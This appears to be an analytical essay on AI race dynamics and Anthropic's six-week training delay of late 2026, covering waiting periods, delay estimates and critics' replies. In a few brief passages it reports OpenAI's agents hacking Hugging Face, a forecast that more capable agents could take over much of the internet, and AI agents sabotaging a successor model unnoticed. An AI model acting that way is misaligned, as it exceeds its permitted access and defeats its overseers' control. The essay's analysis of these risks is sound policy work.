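Rivals who have never heard of an inventor's secret architecture learn nothing from the inventor, so they will not slow down if the inventor stops working on it. But if the inventor has already launched a product that rivals are distilling, pausing improvements to the product would slow those rivals.

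### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A follower could also promise in advance not to take advantage of a careful leader. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

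In the race model, this would be close to ideal. A follower that would rather help the leader than beat it has an enmity near zero, so the leader could choose complete safety even with almost no lead. There would also be fewer teams. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of competitors.

The promise would be hard to apply, however. OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a competitor was safety-conscious and likely to succeed, with billions of dollars at stake. The clause also applies only if the other project is ahead. Epoch AI's index put Anthropic and OpenAI level in October 2026, so neither had a clear reason to step aside for the other.

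It is also uncertain whether the promise still binds OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), agreed with OpenAI when it restructured, requires the company's for-profit arm (the PBC) to publish the Charter and describes the Charter as containing "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain, a campaign that monitored the restructuring, believes the promise to stop and assist survived with the rest of the Charter. But the memorandum does not mention that promise separately or specify what would happen if OpenAI ignored it.

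*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, set out five new principles but left out the promise. Altman expected that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation might lead to a joint pause, but the statement does not commit OpenAI to helping a competitor finish first. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in August, so the company had not withdrawn it.

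OpenAI's directors once considered a merger with Anthropic, though for a different reason. After dismissing Altman in November 2023, they spoke with Amodei about combining the companies under his leadership, but soon moved on to other ideas. According to Daily Sabah, the news infuriated many OpenAI employees, and Altman was back within days. A promise to help a rival depends on the staff as well as the directors, because the staff would have to do the work.

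### When rivals match restraint

Companies have matched a rival's restraint when it was public and required little sacrifice. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman said within about a day that OpenAI would do the same, even though the two men are bitter rivals who had refused to join hands on a stage in India that February. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but it kept the right to remove confidential information from their reports and to ask for delays in publication.

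Letting in a few evaluators is a small burden for a company and does not require it to give up a product. Hugging Face and AI21 likewise gave up little when they followed OpenAI's schedule for GPT-2. An agreement to train less capable models would be a far greater burden, and it might also be illegal. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, so Amodei asked the American government for a narrow exemption that would allow companies to discuss safety. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

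Eight days after that report, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) described a case that four consumers brought under the main American competition law. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed to slow AI down, and they cite the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an exemption and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The allegation may fail, but it gives lawyers a reason to advise against the public announcements that let rivals know a company is holding back.

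Rivals are likely to ignore restraint that they can't see or don't depend on. They gain most by exploiting it when the leader is withholding a finished product and they have a similar one nearly ready, as OpenAI did in November 2022. A leader can reduce that temptation by holding back on something rivals can't quickly sell, such as further training, or by making clear that it will resume if they don't hold back too.

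The inventor can wait safely as long as nobody knows there is anything to compete with. If a rumour gets out, silence may be the worst response, because rivals will have to assume that a launch is close. The inventor could announce that no launch is planned before a given date and let a trusted outsider verify this. The announcement would confirm the rumour, and some rivals would speed up anyway, but it would remove the fear of an imminent launch that led OpenAI to ship a chatbot in two weeks.

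## How much a delay of weeks achieves: Anthropic's slowdown of late 2026

In 2022 Anthropic held back its first chatbot without explaining why. When it held back again in late 2026, it announced the decision, and forecasters published estimates of the effect within two days.

### What Anthropic announced

On November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he says the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before starting, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

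Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning those that advance what AI can do. It did so because its misuse filters did not meet the standard it thought more capable models needed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this had pushed back some launches. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. The release pause applies to models that already exist, while the training delay applies to one that Anthropic has not started pretraining, though some news reports treated the pause and the delay as one.

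Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that train Anthropic's models or run them for users. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were still moving.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend it. He said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

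### Amodei's reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Amodei thought that a group of more capable agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

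In 2023 he saw little sense in a slowdown, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. He also thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability, and they spent that time on alignment.

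In the November essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic does not stop. He calls stopping infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring large benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He would rather influence other companies by example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

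### Why six weeks may delay danger by only days

The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to Lifland. He thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect.

The figure is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run but didn't stop its research. Its researchers can still run smaller experiments, with help from the models they already have, and the January run can use whatever they discover. The new model will arrive late, but it will probably be somewhat better than one started in November. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an algorithmic overhang, in which better methods accumulate between large runs and the next run uses them all at once.

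Anthropic still loses some progress, because the new model will start helping with research later than it would have. If all progress had stopped for the six weeks, the delay would have been 42 days. An estimated delay of 2 to 3 days implies that about 94% of the progress continues.

### How a waiting period adds up

A waiting period also lets research continue, but it applies again to every new generation of models. Let W be the length of the wait in days, and let g be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. In W days with the old model, researchers do work that would have taken W/g days with the new one. Each wait therefore costs

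W × (1 − 1/g) days

If each new model makes research 25% faster, so that g is 1.25, a 14-day wait sets research back by 2.8 days and a 60-day wait by 12. Over ten generations, the losses add up to 28 and 120 days. If each model instead doubled the speed of research, the losses would be two and a half times as large. The formula is only a rough guide, and it stops working if new models arrive so quickly that the waits overlap.

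Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

The AI Futures Project made its own estimates for earlier milestones. The table lists the training delay separately from the waiting periods, and assumes that companies observe the waiting periods throughout the acceleration.

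| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | AI Futures Project |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | AI Futures Project |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | AI Futures Project |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
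| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | AI Futures Project |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | AI Futures Project |

The estimates for waiting periods fit together well, but they all come from the same model, so they do not confirm one another.

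None of these delays comes close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. For waits between 14 and 60 days, each extra day adds just under two days of delay. If that rate continued, companies would need to wait about six months with every generation to delay superintelligence by a year. In August Lifland and colleagues had suggested an even longer wait, in which companies could use a model for AI research only perhaps nine months after they finished training it.

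### The assumptions that matter most

A waiting period delays progress only to the extent that AI is speeding up research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) draws on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI's true contribution is small, g is close to 1 and a wait achieves almost nothing, though there is also less of a runaway process to slow down. A wait delays research most when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when researchers most need time to test it.

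Some research skills may be much harder for AI to learn than others. An AI can practise choosing experiments that raise a test score, but it gets far less feedback on whether a higher score will carry over to real use. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model to explore this. When AI improves at both skills equally fast, as that project assumes, the variant predicts AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. When AI improves at the harder skill only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. Because changing this one assumption moves the date by 20 months, nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether Anthropic's training delay postponed anything by three days.

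The effect of a wait also depends on its rules. Lifland calls his estimate for 60 to 90 days generous because it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company could weaken the rule by deciding that an improved model doesn't count as an advance. It could also start the 14 days two weeks before training ended, so that the wait caused no delay.

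annawang proposes a version that is harder to evade. The developer would save copies of a model during training and send an auditor a hash of each one's weights. It could then use that copy only for safety testing until the waiting period had passed. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any copy was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. The developer could go on training in the meantime. annawang fears that if the rule also stopped training, developers would save fewer copies for testing.

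How much a slowdown delays AI progress worldwide also depends on how many companies wait. If Anthropic waits alone, OpenAI and Google can still use their newest models for research immediately, and the world may reach the same milestones at almost the same time, with a different company in the lead.

An inventor with a new architecture might achieve more by postponing a training run than by waiting before using the system for research. If the inventor does the research without much help from AI, that wait slows nothing. But if nobody else has the idea, delaying a larger version by six weeks could delay the danger by nearly six weeks, provided the inventor doesn't spend the time finding ways to make it more capable.

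### What six weeks of safety work could achieve

The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures how much later the world will reach dangerous AI, not how much safer Anthropic's next model will be. If 100 of the reassigned staff work on safety for six weeks, they will do about eleven and a half person-years of work. Anthropic could therefore still repair a good deal internally, even if the slowdown delays dangerous AI by only a few days.

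Anthropic could have reassigned those people without delaying the training run, but the delay lets them finish some of their work before the new model exists. This matters most for security, because a theft of the weights can't be undone and protection that arrives a month late may be useless. If a rival would otherwise have stolen the model, better security could also preserve more of Anthropic's lead than the delay used up.

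The benefit for alignment is less certain. In six weeks, the company can change its training data or fix a known fault in its training methods, and both are easier before a large run than after it. But six weeks is probably too short to develop a new theory of how to keep a highly capable system honest. Capability research is also continuing at about twice its earlier speed by METR's estimate, so the safety teams have to prepare for a model that is improving while they work.

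The delay also has a commercial cost, though so far it looks small. By the crude conversion used earlier, Anthropic's lead in November was about ten weeks, and a six-week delay could use up more than half of it if rivals carry on as before. But investors did not seem worried. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, but a company considering a pause of a few weeks need not assume that its shareholders will react badly.

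### What Anthropic has said it will show for the time

Anthropic has said it will extend the six-week delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The passage announcing the delay refers to "a higher standard of alignment and security" but gives no way to measure it. Anthropic will therefore decide for itself whether it has met the standard, while every further week of delay costs it money.

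Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of a sacrifice the delay is. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time on their later stages of training anyway. Another thought it would be risky to fake such a public statement, because an employee would probably expose it. Dearnaley pointed to the staff moves as evidence that Anthropic was making real sacrifices. The moves are better evidence than the delay alone, because a company between training runs would have no obvious reason to take more than 100 people off the teams that build its models.

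The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle much of this. CyberScoop lists METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among them. In September Amodei called such evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and said their role includes checking how a company trains its models as well as testing the finished product. They could report when Anthropic had originally planned to start the run, what its computers did in the meantime, and which security and alignment problems it fixed, without publishing details that would help a thief.

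### The responses

Lifland welcomed the waiting period, partly because it lets a company practise a technique it may later need to use for longer. His main objection is that Amodei seems to think developers can make the risk very small without an international agreement and many years of slowdown, both of which Lifland considers necessary. Lifland does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

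They also disagree about how a government should slow AI down. It could limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research, or block companies from training or deploying more capable models until their safety measures have improved to match. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it gives companies a reason to develop better safety measures. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power, and thinks Amodei's method would force officials to make disputed judgements about risk, because the science of measuring it is still poor. Anthropic's delay has the same problem, since the company has to judge in January whether its next model will be safe enough to train.

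The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he needs to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI becomes unstoppable, and that all progress halts during each 14-day wait. The waits would then add up to 6 × 14 = 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate, though he meant his assumptions to be generous. He also objects that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but will not adopt them unless competitors have to do the same. In his view, someone who may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do.

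That conclusion depends on what a unilateral delay achieves. If Anthropic waited 90 days each time and OpenAI did not, OpenAI would probably take the lead, and the world might gain very little time. Häggström's moral argument doesn't depend on how much time the world gains, but Amodei's strategy requires Anthropic to stay close enough to the front to influence others.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) challenges that strategy. He agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei merely asserts that good management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Anthropic's example pulls other companies towards better practices but also towards building superintelligence faster, and Mowshowitz considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate".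 He notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example without being in first place. If so, Anthropic could delay for longer than six weeks without losing all its influence.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, raised a different problem, that Anthropic might keep using a model internally while considering it too dangerous to release. He supports a waiting period but would require the company to make the model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Users would find faults that the company had missed, and the public would see how capable AI had become. He argues that if a company's monitoring is too weak to catch a member of the public making a biological weapon, it is also too weak to catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the next model.

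Patel's rule would discourage companies from keeping their best models secret, but it could also give more people access to a dangerous model. A company under pressure to start its next round of research might release a model before its misuse filters were ready, which is what Anthropic's release pause is meant to prevent. Patel would give companies time to build those filters, and he suggests that public versions could refuse to do advanced AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to catch up. Public release would also reveal the existence of an inventor's secret architecture.

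The main weakness of Anthropic's delay is that rivals can continue while it waits. Shared limits would address this. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, though he acknowledged that some of this would need government support. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also wants to pace AI development.

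### What would show whether the delay worked

The delay was still under way in early December 2026. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January and names the security and alignment problems it has fixed, and its evaluators confirm the fixes, the six weeks will have produced definite results. A second postponement because the work was unfinished would also be good evidence that the company's standard affects when training starts. If the run starts on schedule with only a general statement that the company is satisfied, outsiders will have little reason to think the delay changed much.

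The effect on other companies will take longer to see. OpenAI or Google might adopt a waiting period or postpone a training run, or one of them might use the time to overtake Anthropic, which would show up in test scores during 2027. It will also matter whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days when a rival is close behind, and whether it extends the wait.
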